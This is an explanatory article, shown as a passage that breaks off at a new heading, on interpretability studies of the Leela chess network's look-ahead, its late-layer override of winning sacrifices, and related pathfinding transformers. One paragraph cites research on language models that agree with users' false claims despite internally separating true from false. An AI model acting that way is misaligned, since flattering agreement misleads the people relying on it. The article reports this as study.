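| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Full network | 2268 |

Strength rises at every step, but only slowly between layers 5 and 10. The last layer adds 598 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 97% against the policy from layer 13.

The ranking of the moves has little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12, and the probabilities are about as spread out in the middle of the network as at the end, so the layers don't simply become more confident in an early favourite. In one puzzle that Leela solves, the correct knight sacrifice first takes the lead at layer 6. It then falls behind a queen check in layers 9 and 10 and a quiet rook move in layer 12, but finishes with a probability of 88%.

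### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move has the highest probability at some middle layer but not in the output. In one example, the winning line starts with the queen capturing on f1 with check, and mate follows on the next move. Leela moves the queen to c8 instead.

| Source of the probabilities | Queen captures on f1 | Queen moves to c8 |
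|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

When the researchers gave Leela the position after each move, its value head put the winning chances at 99.8% after the capture and 0.3% after the move to c8, which Leela had chosen. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head likewise rates the winning move above Leela's choice when given the positions that follow.

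The researchers collected these puzzles with Jenner and colleagues' filters for difficult, nearly forced lines. (Their thresholds for Little Demon 2 match Cruz's, so they probably come from Jenner and colleagues' code, which the researchers reused.) Leela still had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves, so forgetting is common among such positions.

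Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, meaning the player's material balance falls below its starting value at some point in the line. Leela plays a quiet move instead of the solution in 68.3% of cases. The filters favour puzzles with sacrifices, which explains some of their high share. But the pattern also appears in the 10,000 puzzles Ruoss and colleagues used, where 57% of forgotten puzzles and 26% of solved ones involve a sacrifice.

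### Does look-ahead still work in these puzzles?

A correct move at a middle layer doesn't have to come from look-ahead. In the forgotten puzzles, 76.9% of the correct moves are checks and 77.9% are captures, and Leela's early layers favour captures in general. In the example above, the queen capture is already the top move after layer 0, when Leela has probably not computed any continuation. A puzzle also counts as forgotten if just one earlier layer gets it right, which can happen by chance.

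Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching gave a similar pattern, with an unusually large effect at the 3rd move's target square that faded after layer 11. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could test, patching this square lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than the 95th percentile for a random square. The expected rate would be about 5% if the target were no different from a random square, although a random square is again a lenient comparison.

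The effects are somewhat smaller in forgotten puzzles than in solved ones. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to the correct move's lower probability, which means its log odds can fall less. Log odds have no lower limit in principle, but in the published examples the output seldom gives any legal move less than about 0.2%, or log odds of about −6.2. The correct move's median probability is 15.9% in forgotten puzzles and 79.5% in solved ones, so its log odds can fall by about 4.5 and 7.6 respectively before reaching that level. The explanation is therefore plausible, although look-ahead might also be weaker in forgotten puzzles.

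Zeroing the L12H12 weight from the third move's target to the first move's target lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, as it had in solved ones. In the f1 example, this reduced the probability of the capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

These effects show that look-ahead contributes to whatever probability the correct move retains, but not that look-ahead is why the move ranks first. To test that, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which the solution ranked first at layer 13 and patching had indicated look-ahead. They zeroed the L12H12 weight and checked whether the solution still ranked first there.

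| Attention weights set to zero | Solution no longer leads at layer 13 |
|---|---|
| L12H12, from the 3rd move's target to the 1st's | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The same target-to-target weight in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The largest other weight in each of those two heads | 7.5% |

(L13H3 is one of four further heads that the researchers took from *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. It and L12H17 behaved like L12H12 in forgotten puzzles, while the other two had no visible effect.)

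The difference from the controls is good evidence that some of the middle-layer solutions depend on look-ahead. In 55.6% of the puzzles, however, the solution remained the top-ranked move with both weights removed. Sandmann and colleagues point out that information about the 3rd move may have reached the 1st move's target by other routes. Alternatively, these solutions may have come from a simple preference for checks and captures.

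Bilinear probes predicted the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in solved ones. Probes on a randomly initialised network also did worse on forgotten puzzles, so their 3rd moves are probably harder to predict in general. The probes also had fewer forgotten puzzles to train on, because 70% of each set gave them about 6,050 forgotten puzzles and 16,500 solved ones. The 11-point gap is therefore weak evidence that Leela represents the continuation less well in forgotten puzzles.

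The altered positions from the patching experiment could help show whether a middle layer finds the winning move by calculation or by luck. Each position differs slightly from the original, so that the solution fails. If the layer still gave the failed sacrifice the highest probability, it would probably be favouring that type of move. If it no longer ranked the sacrifice first, some part of the network must have detected that the line no longer worked.

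### Measuring each layer's preference for safety

Since Leela mostly replaces forcing moves with quiet ones, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned a general preference for safe play. They measured this with terms from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation, such as the safety of each king and the threats each side makes. For a concept c and a move m, they computed how much the move changes the concept's value:

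Δc(m) = c(position after m) − c(position before m)

They then averaged these changes over all legal moves, weighted by the probability π that a layer gives each move:

Δc(layer) = Σₘ π(m) × Δc(m)

Suppose that an attacking move increases the player's threats by 60 centipawns and a quiet move by 10. A layer that gives the attacking move 70% probability and the quiet move 30% scores 45, while one that gives them 20% and 80% scores 20. The measure therefore describes which moves a layer favours, whereas McGrath and colleagues tested what information AlphaZero's layers contain about the same concepts.

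The researchers applied the method to 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. Early and middle layers assign higher probabilities to moves that create threats and expose the opposing king. From about layer 11, the probabilities shift towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

This alone doesn't show that caution causes the forgotten puzzles. The later layers are also much stronger, and a stronger player makes fewer reckless attacks. The concept values are static, so they don't show whether a dangerous-looking move leads to a forced win.

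### Steering against caution

Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to test for a causal effect. For each concept and layer, they computed a gradient, the direction in the activations that most quickly increases the output's preference for the concept. They averaged it over all 64 squares in 10,000 positions from ordinary games and scaled the result to length 1, giving a direction v. They then added αnv to every square's vector, where n is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer and α is the strength. The most effective setting used the concept of the opponent's threats at layer 13, with α = −0.5. This moved each vector by half the typical length in the direction that weakens Leela's preference for reducing those threats.

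Steering raised the share of the 10,000 general puzzles that Leela solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The researchers chose the steering strength on a random half of the puzzles and tested it on the other half, repeating this 200 times, so the gain doesn't come from tuning on the test puzzles. Over the whole set, Leela solved 519 additional puzzles with steering and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the puzzles in the separate forgotten collection.

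In the general set, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. These percentages and the total of 519 imply that the set contained roughly 450 forgotten puzzles and 700 that no layer solved. Forgetting would then account for about two-fifths of Leela's failures on ordinary puzzles.

By the same arithmetic, about 240 of the 519 gains came from puzzles in which no layer had ranked the solution first. Steering must therefore do more than restore moves that Leela ranked first in one layer and later dropped. It seems to make the network play more aggressively in general, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is so often a sacrifice or a check. Aggressive play can also be wrong, as the 129 losses show. Puzzles contain far more winning sacrifices than ordinary games, so only a tournament could show whether the steered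 network plays better overall.

All four safety-related concepts worked in the expected direction, although the player's own king safety helped only in the last layers. The 50 random directions did much worse. Directions for some other concepts also helped, but less. Whenever the procedure could select from all the concepts, it selected a safety-related one.

The "threats" direction may simply favour captures and checks, whatever their risk. Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each concept separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidates in a position. Concepts that separate these moves better tend to steer better, but three of the four safety-related concepts improved play by clearly more than this relationship predicts, and the opponent's threats exceeded the prediction most. A direct control would be to steer with a vector built to raise the probability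 of checks and captures. If it recovered as many forgotten puzzles, there would be less reason to describe the override in terms of safety.

Steering also works surprisingly early in the network. A push at layer 2 towards exposing the opposing king raised the share of general puzzles solved to 92.1%, with 186 losses. In the forgotten puzzles it recovered, the solution's probability stayed close to normal through the middle layers, and about three-quarters of the gain in log odds came from the final layer. The push therefore seems to weaken the override more than it helps Leela find the solution.

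### Is the quiet move what training asks for?

Leela's policy head is trained to match how often the search visits each move, not to solve puzzles. Favouring the quiet move might therefore be correct, if the search would also have favoured it. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the search on every puzzle with the settings used to produce Leela's training data.

On the forgotten puzzles, the resulting target gives the solution 93.1% of the visits on average, and the solution is the most visited move 99.4% of the time. If these positions had appeared in training, the target would almost always have favoured the solution. The researchers ran the search with T82, but an earlier network produced the games T82 was trained on, so the historical targets might have been somewhat different.

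Training produces a last layer that overrides correct moves partly because this layer helps more often than it hurts. The training loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the target, and lower is better.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of layer 13's policy | 1.716 | 1.026 |
| Average loss of the final policy | 2.223 | 0.523 |
| Puzzles where layer 13 is closer to the target | 77.5% | 7.3% |

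The last layer increases the loss by 0.507 on an average forgotten puzzle and reduces it by 0.503 on an average solved one. Solved puzzles outnumber forgotten ones by 2.7 to 1, so the last layer helps overall, even in this collection full of sacrifices. Training adjusts one set of weights to all positions, so it can keep a preference that usually helps even if it increases the loss in rare positions.

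The value head also misses these wins before the solution's first move is played. In the starting positions of forgotten puzzles, it predicts a win only 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 63.0% for solved puzzles. After that move, the figure for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the low starting value to the moves Leela's policy would play. For each legal move, they multiplied the policy's probability by the predicted chance of winning after it. These products add up to 23.0%, close to the value head's 21.6%, so the two heads are consistent with each other. But the value head learned from games in which the search chose the moves, and the search would nearly always find the solution, so the value head's low estimate is also a mistake. If a middle layer has calculated a win, that information doesn't fully reach either output.

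The complete engine usually recovers, because it evaluates positions after moves have been made. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average evaluation found below the move, P is the policy head's probability for it, n is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits to all the moves from that position and c controls how much the search explores. A low P delays the first visits to the solution. Once the search has tried it, a high Q attracts more visits.

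The researchers compared the normal engine with one that took its move probabilities from layer 13 but kept the normal value head. The search budget is the number of positions, or nodes, the engine may examine. The table shows how often each engine played the solution's first move in the forgotten puzzles.

| Search budget | Final policy | Layer 13's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 node (no search) | 0.0% | 43.7% |
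| 8 nodes | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 nodes | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 nodes | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 nodes | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With enough search, the override makes almost no difference to the chosen move. On solved puzzles, the normal policy scores 100% without search, compared with 76.7% for layer 13's policy, but layer 13's policy reaches 98.6% with just 8 nodes of search.

### What happens in the last layer

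In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the solution still leads after the last layer's attention step, so Leela must override it in the next step, which can't bring in information from other squares. That step is therefore more likely to reweight information already present than to calculate a new defence for the opponent. In the remaining puzzles, the solution loses its lead earlier, and a mistaken calculation is harder to rule out. For example, Leela might represent a reply that seems to refute the sacrifice but doesn't.

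Look-ahead and a general preference could both affect the same move's score. Suppose, as a simplification, that look-ahead adds 3 to a sacrifice's score and a preference for safety subtracts 4. The sacrifice then scores 1 lower than it would with neither, but removing the look-ahead would still lower its log odds by 3. This would explain how patching can detect working look-ahead in puzzles that Leela gets wrong. A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that a network didn't look ahead, much as Maia-2's blunders don't show that it fails to represent the threats it ignores.

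No one has yet traced the override to particular neurons, and Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't describe its mechanism. Steering shows that the output is sensitive to directions related to safety, but it doesn't show that Leela has a separate component for caution. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes, but they ran the patching, ablation and steering experiments only on T82.

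Language models sometimes show a similar pattern. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies the logit lens to models that agree with a user's false claim. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the signal separating correct from incorrect claims peaks in the middle layers and weakens towards the output. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the signal is strongest at the last layer, so there is no sign of a late override.

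## Could recognition of multi-move patterns explain the same results?

The patching and ablation experiments show that Leela's choice of move depends on information at the squares of later moves. The LessWrong forum user p.b. accepts this but doubts that it is evidence of look-ahead. In comments on Jenner's post about the study, p.b. argued that a network could produce all of these results by recognising patterns that span several moves.

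### The objection

In the knight puzzle, White plays a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook mates on h4. According to p.b., a network first learns a rough rule that the knight move is often good when the opposing king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. Further training adds exceptions. The sacrifice fails if Black has a bishop on d2, which can move to h6 and block the check, or a knight on g2, which guards h4. After enough games, the rule predicts very accurately when the sacrifice works.

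To apply this rule, the network needs to represent whether a rook could safely land on h4. It might well store that information at h4, and damaging it would then lower the probability of the knight move. Because the policy head scores the knight move partly from g6, the network would also have to carry the information from h4 to g6, as attention head L12H12 does. A probe could also pick out h4, since that square is part of the pattern. The two accounts differ only in how the network obtains the information, so according to p.b., these methods can't separate them even in principle.

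In his interview with Filan, Jenner called it unlikely that the 3rd move's target square matters only because such squares tend to be heuristically important. Patching that square has a larger effect on average than patching the most important other square in each puzzle. This is a good argument against heuristics that ignore the rook move. But if the model recognizes a multi-move pattern, h4 would matter because the rook will land there, and patching it would have the same large effect. Jenner also acknowledged that it is hard to rule out other explanations for the intervention results.

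Leela's newer BT4 network seems to contain patterns about future moves. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes many of the network's features in words and checks the descriptions with simple rules. One feature in the second layer marks squares where the opposing queen threatens mate in one, and the rule holds for 67.0% of the squares where the feature is active. A later feature marks squares where an opposing rook or queen could give check within two moves, even with up to two pieces in the way. Its rule holds 98.3% of the time. BT4 is very unlikely to have worked through a line of play by its second layer, so the queen feature is probably a learned pattern.

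Jenner replied to p.b. that there is no sharp boundary between patterns and look-ahead. A network could learn the knight sacrifice for these exact squares only, or also for the mirror image with the king on a8. It could learn more generally that the h7 pawn can't really protect g6 in such positions, which would also help it find captures on g6 by other pieces. Jenner places Leela somewhere between the most specific and the most general of these mechanisms. He considers the attention heads the best evidence that very different positions share a mechanism. L12H12, for example, connects different pairs of squares in different puzzles, which would be surprising if Leela had learned a separate mechanism for every pattern.

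In response, p.b. granted that Leela has general circuits for simple facts, such as whether a bishop can reach a square, but doubted that it can combine them in new ways. Suppose the training games never included a rook mate that a bishop could block. A network that looks ahead would represent the position after the rook move and find the bishop's block from its general knowledge of how bishops move. A pattern-based network would have the same knowledge of bishops but no exception for this case, so it would still sacrifice the knight.

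This is a stricter standard than Jenner and colleagues' definition of look-ahead, which requires only that a network use representations of later moves to choose the current one. A pattern detector that represents the rook's mate on h4 arguably meets that definition, so much of the disagreement is about how general the mechanism is.

### A test with composed problems

To look for signs of calculation, p.b. ran Leela's network on composed chess problems, which people invent rather than take from games. The positions in these problems are often unlike those in games, and composers usually try to make the first move hard to guess.

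The problems came from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. p.b. removed those with invented rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, which left 54,424 of the 193,704 problems. White moves first and wins in all of them. In many, White is so far ahead that several moves win and the challenge is to find the fastest mate, which Leela isn't trained to do. So p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, including 1,274 in which White mates in fewer than ten moves.

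Leela's first choice was correct in just over half of the 1,895 problems. Its other results differed from those expected of a player who calculates.

| | A player who calculates | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Longer mates | Solves them less often | Solves them more often overall |
| Winning chances predicted for solved mates | Fall as the mate gets longer | About 40% at every length |
| Solved mates compared with unsolved ones | Much higher winning chances when solved | About 40% compared with 30% |
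| Solved problems with White far behind in material | High winning chances | Winning chances near zero |

Longer mates are harder to calculate because every move is another opportunity for error. A mate in n takes 2n − 1 moves, counting both players. If a player has a 10% chance of misjudging each one, the chance of calculating the whole line correctly is

0.9^(2n − 1)

or 73% for a mate in two, 48% for a mate in four and 21% for a mate in eight. A player who has found a forced mate should also be confident of winning, however many pieces White is behind.

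The first row is weak evidence because p.b. explains it by how the problems are composed. The composer of a short mate has few moves to work with and is likely to make the first one surprising, while a longer mate can begin more naturally. The first moves of longer mates would then be easier to guess, which could hide a decline in Leela's ability to calculate them. If the 7th move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead, as Cruz's experiments suggest, look-ahead can reach the end of a mate in four at most, and Leela would have to rely on something else for longer mates.

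The winning chances are harder to explain away. Jenner guessed that many of the problems are too difficult for Leela, and that it often finds the first move because it looks natural, without representing why the move wins. His own study used Little Demon 2 to filter out such cases, so Leela's success on the remaining puzzles was better evidence that it had detected the tactic.

A rough calculation shows how often Leela might have calculated the mate. Suppose that it predicts 95% winning chances when it has, and 30% when it has only guessed the first move, as in the unsolved mates. If it calculated a share f of the solved mates, the average would be

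0.95f + 0.30(1 − f) = 0.40

which gives f ≈ 15%. On these assumptions, Leela guessed about 85% of the mates it solved, as Jenner suspected, but the results still leave room for some calculation.

Puzzles from real games also fit his reply. In Sandmann and colleagues' difficult Lichess puzzles, the value head's average predicted chance of a win was about 41 percentage points higher for solved puzzles than for forgotten ones, compared with 10 points in the composed mates. The comparison is rough because forgotten puzzles are only one kind of failure and the two groups may differ in material.

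The forgotten puzzles also cast doubt on an assumption behind the test, p.b.'s view that a network should predict a win if it has found a mate. Sandmann and colleagues found signs of look-ahead in most of the forgotten puzzles they could test, although the value head generally rated the winning side's chances as low. Information about a winning line can evidently affect the policy head without affecting the value head much. A low predicted chance of winning is therefore only weak evidence that Leela hasn't looked ahead.

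The value head usually predicts much better chances when it is given the position after the correct first move, but an outside program has already made that move. In the knight puzzle, the value head would receive a board with the knight on g6. A better evaluation of this board wouldn't show that Leela had represented any later move when it was choosing from the original position. The value head might look ahead from the new position, but it might equally recognise a pattern there.

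A version of the test with Little Demon 2 would be informative. When Jenner raised the idea of a filter, p.b. said he had considered using a weaker model but expected critics to object that he had selected problems networks are bad at. Researchers could avoid this objection by keeping all the problems and grouping them by the probability Little Demon 2 gives the first move. If Leela's winning chances rose sharply for the solved problems where that probability is lowest, its success on them would probably involve more than a natural-looking first move. Researchers should also check whether Leela plays the rest of the solution, since p.b. counted a problem as solved after one correct move.

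### How much of Leela's strength is at stake

Jenner thinks it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and he expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. p.b. concedes that the results are consistent with a mixture in which Leela relies mostly on patterns and look-ahead occasionally helps. They still disagree about whether the composed problems rule out a substantial role for look-ahead. Jenner objects that these problems are as unrepresentative of normal play as his own puzzles.

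They also disagree about how a network would get from patterns to calculation. p.b. thinks a network that learns a general algorithm no longer needs much of its stored knowledge, so training should reach a turning point where the network starts to discard it. This happens in some small networks trained on toy tasks, but p.b. doubts that it happened in Leela. Jenner pictures a range from a table of memorised positions to an exhaustive tree search with no heuristics. He sees no turning point on this range and considers Leela far from both ends.

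A network can get better at finding tactical moves while getting worse at chess. As a control, *Beyond Search-Imitation* fine-tuned BT4 on puzzles alone. The network's accuracy on 100,000 Lichess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating without search fell by about 258 Elo points. It may have played too aggressively outside puzzles, or training may have damaged other knowledge. Even with strong evidence of look-ahead in puzzles, we would therefore know little about how much it contributes to ordinary play.

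### Tests on unfamiliar positions

A network with a general method of looking ahead should keep much of its tactical ability when the pieces are arranged in unfamiliar ways. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) reports the most thorough test of this kind. The test used a transformer of about 270 million parameters, trained on Ruoss and colleagues' data to predict Stockfish's preferred move from a text description of the board.

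They first removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million training positions. These were positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those where one side has three queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the transformer on positions of the types they had removed, on shuffled starting positions, and on artificial boards where White has 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a lone king. The transformer was not restricted to legal moves.

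| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Whole puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Puzzles of the removed types | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | |
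| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | |

The transformer's knowledge of the rules generalises well. It made four illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles, all involving a pinned piece, although 342 of the puzzles contained a pinned piece. General language models do much worse on unfamiliar boards. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested several models on 500 well-known opening positions, 500 positions reached by random moves and 500 with pieces placed at random. At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash chose illegal moves in 0.2% of the opening positions, 8.2% of those reached by random moves and 51.6% of those with randomly placed pieces. But legal moves can't settle the dispute over Leela, because p.b. already accepts that chess networks have general circuits for how the pieces move.

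The puzzles are more relevant because they show that the transformer can solve tactics on boards with combinations of pieces it never met in training. Its accuracy was slightly lower on these unfamiliar puzzles, but with 1,000 puzzles in each set, the small drops could be due to chance. However, an extra piece, such as a third queen, may play no part in the tactic, and a detector for queen forks can work just as well when there are more queens. To test whether the transformer can handle new combinations, researchers would need puzzles where the tactic works only because of the extra piece.

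The lower agreement with Stockfish in other positions is hard to interpret, because a player with three queens often has many winning moves. This problem is probably greatest on the boards with many knights and rooks. A typical board of this kind might have about 65 legal moves, so a random choice would match Stockfish's move about 1.5% of the time. The transformer's 2.0% is barely better, but many of its moves may still have been winning. The loss in winning chances after each move would be a better measure.

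Unfamiliar positions can also be inherently harder. Pleiss and colleagues ran the full Leela engine for two seconds on each position, and its average loss per move ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns across the three sets. Since the engine was searching, some of this variation probably comes from difficulty rather than novelty. A network's poor play on random boards is therefore not enough to show that it relies on patterns.

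### Chess960 and a variant with a different goal

Ruoss and colleagues' 9-million-parameter model was rated 515 Elo points lower in Chess960 (also called Fischer random chess) than in standard chess when it played other programs. Mészáros and colleagues had their transformer play 100 games against each of Stockfish's five weakest settings. It scored 61% in standard chess and 36% in Chess960, a fall of about 180 Elo points. This fall may have been smaller because Mészáros and colleagues let full-strength Stockfish play the first ten moves for both sides, so the transformer avoided the most unfamiliar part of the game.

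On Lichess, by contrast, the transformer's rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in standard bullet chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar openings and patterns, so Chess960 weakens them too. But Lichess rates the two games separately, and the transformer's opponents had an average rating of 2041 in Chess960 and 1572 in standard chess. They were human in 57% of the Chess960 games but only 14% of the standard games. The tournament is a fairer comparison because the opponents were the same.

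A fall of 180 points suggests that the transformer depends partly on familiar positions, but it doesn't show which part of its play does. A network that looked several moves ahead would still have to judge the positions it reached, and it could judge them less accurately in Chess960. The test also scores only whole games, so a few bad moves in quiet positions could account for much of the fall.

Mészáros and colleagues also tested the transformer on Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. It still chose legal moves 96.0% of the time. It won 76 of its 500 games, 45 as Black and 31 as White, and finished last in a tournament against five weak settings of a Stockfish version built for chess variants. Captures are often good in ordinary chess and also serve Black's goal in Horde, so some of its wins as Black may come from patterns learned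 from ordinary chess. Its losses are poor evidence against look-ahead, because nothing in its input or training specified the new goal. A network could calculate a line correctly and still choose a bad move if it judged the final position by the wrong standard.

For Leela, a more direct test would use tactical puzzles from Chess960 games. Researchers would first have to check that Leela's training games didn't include Chess960. They could then match the puzzles to ordinary ones of equal difficulty, measured by how many positions Stockfish must search to find the solution, because this measure doesn't depend on familiarity. They could apply Jenner and colleagues' future-move probe to the Chess960 puzzles without retraining it, and repeat the patching experiments. If accuracy and the patching effects stayed about the same, a large store of specific patterns would be a less likely explanation.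 No one appears to have published this experiment.

### Longer lines at equal difficulty

Networks like Leela do worse on longer mates in some tests. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, BT4 solved 77% of mates in four, compared with 93.9% of puzzles in general. But the two sets differ in more than length, and pattern recognition could also explain a drop on longer mates, since patterns with more pieces and conditions should be harder to learn.

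BT4 can get short mates wrong too. In a position from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, the queen can mate by capturing on h7, but BT4 ranks another move first, at 35.8%. A network that reliably calculated even one move ahead would not rank another move above checkmate. The study attributes this ranking partly to BT4 giving too much weight to defensive considerations around the pawn on g2. That may be a general preference overriding a correct calculation, as in the forgotten puzzles, so the example doesn't rule out look-ahead.

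Using Lichess puzzle ratings to hold difficulty fixed could be misleading, because the ratings are based on how often people solve each puzzle, and people find longer lines harder. A long puzzle with the same rating as a short one is therefore likely to have a more natural first move. A network that relied on patterns might then do better on the longer puzzles, while one that calculated might do about equally well on both. Grouping puzzles by the probability that a weak network assigns to the correct first move would control more directly for how easy that move is to guess.

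Razlighi and colleagues built a cleaner test for pathfinding. The correct first move depended on which of two otherwise identical corridors contained a wall, and only the distance to the wall varied. A model trained to draw just the first move did not respond to walls more than two squares away. With the same amount of training, a model trained to draw the whole route responded to walls up to twelve squares away. The training target can therefore determine how far away information can be and still affect a model's first move. Leela's policy head resembles the first model in that its target covers only the next move, but that target comes from a search, and Leela was trained on far more data.

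A similar chess test would use pairs of positions with the same forcing line, where a small change in one position makes the line fail at its 3rd, 5th or 7th move. If Leela had a general method of looking ahead, its accuracy should depend mainly on how many moves ahead the line failed, and much less on how common the pattern was in its training games.

Improved accuracy on long mates wouldn't necessarily mean deeper calculation either. *Beyond Search-Imitation* reports that fine-tuning BT4 through games against itself raised its accuracy on mates in four from 77% to 81%. Across the paper's puzzles, however, the newly solved ones were those where BT4 had already ranked the solution second or third. Fine-tuning recovered none of the solutions to which BT4 had given a probability below about 5%. It seems to have reordered moves that BT4 already rated highly, rather than helped it find wins it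 had missed entirely.

### New tasks and withheld patterns

Help-mates would test whether Leela's mechanism transfers to another task. In a help-mate, both players cooperate to checkmate one of the kings, so patterns based on the opponent's best defence are of little use. The pieces still move normally, and solving one requires following a line of play. p.b. expects Leela to learn help-mates much more easily if it has a general look-ahead algorithm than if it relies on patterns.

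Jenner also expects Leela to learn help-mates faster than a new network would, but mostly because it could reuse knowledge closer to patterns. Fast learning alone therefore wouldn't distinguish the accounts. Researchers could compare Leela with a copy in which they had disabled L12H12 and the other heads that carry information between future moves. If the copy learned help-mates much more slowly, the mechanism found in ordinary puzzles probably contributes to the new task. Disabling an equal number of other heads would control for general damage.

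The most direct test would control what a network is trained on. One of p.b.'s proposals is to train a network both to choose the best move and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. Researchers would leave examples of one tactical pattern out of the mate-prediction task but keep them in the move-choice task. A network that looked ahead could follow the moves it had learned and recognise the mate at the end, while one that relied on patterns would not have learned to connect this pattern with mate.

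Jenner expects the network to still predict the mate if the missing pattern is narrow, because both tasks use the same internal layers. He is less sure if the pattern is a broad category, such as all back-rank mates. A network that handled only the narrow case would therefore fit both accounts.

Mészáros and colleagues' filtered training set suggests that such an experiment is feasible. Researchers could remove every position in which a bishop blocks a rook's mate, train a network on the rest, and test whether it avoids sacrifices that this defence refutes. They could then train other networks on data that included some of these blocks, such as only those on the h-file or only those against a queen. Comparing the networks would show how similar the training examples must be to a new position before a network can find the defence.

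## What does fuller evidence of search inside a network look like?

No one has described how Leela's network finds the later moves of a line. For some smaller networks that solve simpler problems, researchers can state most of the algorithm, which gives a standard for judging the evidence from chess.

### A transformer that works backwards through a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a transformer to find paths in trees. A tree is a set of points, called nodes, joined by arrows so that every node except the root has exactly one parent. Each tree had 16 nodes, with at most two children per node. The input listed the arrows, followed by a goal node and the root, and the network output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. The goal was always a leaf, a node with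 no children. The network had six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees with their arrows in random order, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

Suppose that the root R leads to A and B, A leads to C, and C leads to the goal G. At R, the network has to choose between A and B, and the arrows leaving R don't reveal which is right. Starting from G is easier because each node has only one parent, so the chain must run from G to C to A to R. The network traces this chain in a single pass, before it outputs A:

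1. In layer 1, the token at the end of each arrow receives a copy of the node where the arrow starts, so the token for C now also contains A. The last token of the input receives a copy of the goal.
2. In layer 2, the attention head at the last token attends to the arrow that ends at G and copies its start, C.
3. Each later layer repeats this for the node that the previous layer found, climbing one level.

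Six layers therefore allow at most five steps up the tree.

Linear probes support the first step. They identified the whole arrow from the token at its end with an F1 score of 0.11 at the input and 1.00 after layer 1. The score for identifying the goal from the last token rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested the climbing with causal scrubbing, a stricter relative of activation patching. If their account is right, the output of the head in layer 4 should depend only on which node lies three steps above the goal. They replaced that output with its value from a different tree that had the same node in that position. Researchers use ordinary patching to look for damage, but this replacement should change nothing important. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept nearly all of its performance.

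On longer paths, the network also uses tokens that hold no other useful information, such as commas, to trace chains from other nodes in parallel. For example, the last token might hold the chain from B to C to G while a comma holds the chain from A to E to B, and joining them gives the whole route from A to G. After layer 4, a linear probe recovered these partial routes with an F1 score of about 0.93. Patching the tokens that held them had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away, a minimal effect at five steps and a significant effect beyond that. The number of layers therefore predicts the path length at which the network starts to need another method.

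The last two layers add a heuristic for paths too long for the network's general algorithm. They raise the scores of the current node's children that are not leaves, because a leaf other than the goal is a dead end.

Each node in the tree has only one parent, so working back from the goal towards the root involves no alternatives to compare and is not search as defined here. This shortcut isn't available in chess, where many different moves can lead to the same kind of checkmate. The main experiments also swap activations between trees without steering the network towards a different path. The detailed analysis covers only inputs that list the arrows from the leaves up to the root.

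The five-step limit applies to a single pass. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies whether a one-layer transformer can solve the same kind of task by writing out the path from goal to root and then reversing it, using a longer output in place of extra layers. Leela cannot do this when it chooses a move without tree search.

### Routes that a Sokoban agent has not yet taken

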